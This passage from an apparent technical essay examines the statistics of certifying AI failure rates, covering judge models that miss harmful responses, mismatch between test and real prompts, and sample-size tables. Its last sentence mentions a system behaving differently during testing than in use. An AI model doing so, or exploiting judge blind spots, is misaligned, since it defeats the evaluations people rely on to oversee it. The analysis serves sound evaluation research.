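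The evidence for the tool's accuracy is on a much coarser scale. Levy and Perl cite an experiment on language models with typing errors in the input, in which the estimates were within 0.17 percentage points of an exhaustive count. That accuracy would be excellent for a 5% bar, but the error is 1.7 million times the proposed limit. With typing errors, the scores often fail the test for normality, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formal guarantee is then lost. One of their remedies is to narrow the range of disturbances until the scores look normal, which certifies the system only for disturbances that suit the method.

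*gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) extends the tool from single images to whole categories, with 100 images per category and a tolerance of 5 percentage points, which is 50 million times the one-in-a-billion limit. For scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality allows up to a 61% chance that such an estimate is too optimistic by more than this tolerance. The paper reports a chance below 0.16% for every category. It gets this figure by replacing the full range of scores with five standard deviations on either side of the mean, which again relies on a normal distribution.

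### When the judge misses failures

Collecting more items reduces the error from random sampling, but not the error from a faulty judge. Suppose a judge model catches 70% of harmful responses and never flags a harmless one. A candidate with a true failure rate of 6% should fail the 5% bar, but its measured rate is 0.7 × 6% = 4.2%. More testing makes a false certification more likely, because evidence accumulates that the measured rate is below 5%. With the best possible bet, the candidate earns a certificate after about 4,200 items on average.

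The correction is simple if the developer knows the judge's error rates. Let a be the share of harmful responses that the judge flags and f the share of harmless ones. The measured rate is then a × p + f × (1 − p), so the developer should replace the bar with

a × p0 + f × (1 − p0).

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) uses the same relation to correct a detector of hidden states inside a model. In the example, the corrected bar is 0.7 × 5% = 3.5%, which takes 85 clean items instead of 59.

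The developer must estimate the judge's error rates from human labels. Suppose experts collect 100 harmful responses and the judge flags 70 of them. The developer can say with 97.5% confidence that the judge catches at least 60%, which lowers the corrected bar to 3%. Estimating that bound uses half of the 5% error level, and testing against the 3% bar with the other half takes 122 clean items. The developer can safely treat false alarms as zero, since they only raise the measured rate.

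The source of the 100 harmful responses is the weak point. If the candidate fails 2% of the time, experts would have to read about 5,000 of its responses to find 100 harmful ones. They will probably use responses from less safe models instead, but a judge that catches 70% of those models' crude failures may catch far fewer of the candidate's subtle ones.

Labelling a random sample of the candidate's own responses avoids this problem. The developer treats the judge's verdict as a prediction and corrects it the same way as predicted benchmark scores. Suppose humans check each response with 10% probability. An unchecked response keeps the judge's score, while a checked one gets that score plus ten times the difference between the human's score and the judge's. A failure that the judge misses therefore counts as 10 one time in ten and as 0 otherwise, which averages to the correct score of 1.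 In the example, the judge misses failures in 1.8% of all responses, and the correction raises the average from 4.2% to the true 6%.

The correction may save no human work, though, because humans still have to look for failures that the judge can't see. Because a missed failure can count as 10, the developer's bets have to be so small that a candidate with no failures needs at least 598 responses to pass, and humans check about 60 of them. Without the judge, they could have certified the candidate in a fixed test by checking 59 responses.

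Comparing forecasts with real use doesn't reveal this kind of error either, because Williams and colleagues applied the same graders to the simulated and real responses. If a grader misses 30% of harassment in both, the forecast looks just as accurate, but both measured rates are too low.

### When test prompts differ from real ones

Real use may differ from the population that the certificate covers. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose tests include little snow and whose owner lives in a snowy region. Suppose a situation makes up a share ε of the test items and a larger share δ of real use, and the candidate's failure rate is higher by L in this situation than elsewhere. Srivastava proves that for any way of estimating the failure rate in use from m random test items, there is a case in which the average error is at least

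(δL/4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ.

As in Talwar's argument, the proof compares two candidates that the test may not distinguish. Here the candidates differ only in this situation, and the probability that it never comes up is (1 − ε)ᵐ.

Suppose the situation makes up 1 in 1,000 test items and 20% of real use, and the candidate always fails in that situation but never elsewhere. It then fails in 20% of real use but passes the 59-item test 94% of the time. By the formula, the average error in such a case can't be reliably kept below 4.7 percentage points.

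Srivastava calculates that 2,996 items give a 95% chance of encountering the situation at least once. That would alert a developer who reads every failure, but it wouldn't change the verdict. One failure in 2,996 items is far below the 5% bar, and the candidate meets the bar on the test population, so testing more items from that population would only confirm the verdict.

The developer can protect the certificate by assuming a limit on the mismatch between test and use. If no kind of prompt is more than k times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most k times the test rate, by the same reasoning that covers unknown subgroups. In the example k is 200, so the developer has to certify a bar of 0.025% on the test, which takes 11,982 test items without a failure.

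A small share of real prompts may also resemble nothing in the test. If this share is 1%, the failure rate in use can be up to one percentage point higher than on the test. The developer can allow for this by testing against 4% when the bar is 5%, but subtracting a point from a bar of 1% or less leaves no positive rate to test against. The table combines this allowance with the one for the judge.

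| Bar | Clean items with a perfect judge | If the judge may catch only 60% of failures | If 1% of real prompts are also new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 122 | 152 |
| 1% | 299 | 613 | impossible |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 61,480 | impossible |

For a chatbot, the mismatch between past and future prompts may be modest. Williams and colleagues estimate that, with a perfect simulation of the product, the change in prompts would have caused errors of at most about 2.5-fold for GPT-5.4. They also ran simulations on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that outside evaluators can use. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

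Both results come from successive versions of one product. Williams and colleagues warn that new abilities or tools can bring prompts unlike any in earlier conversations. An allowance for new prompts also assumes that the candidate responds to familiar prompts as it did in the test, and no certificate covers a system that behaves differently during testing.
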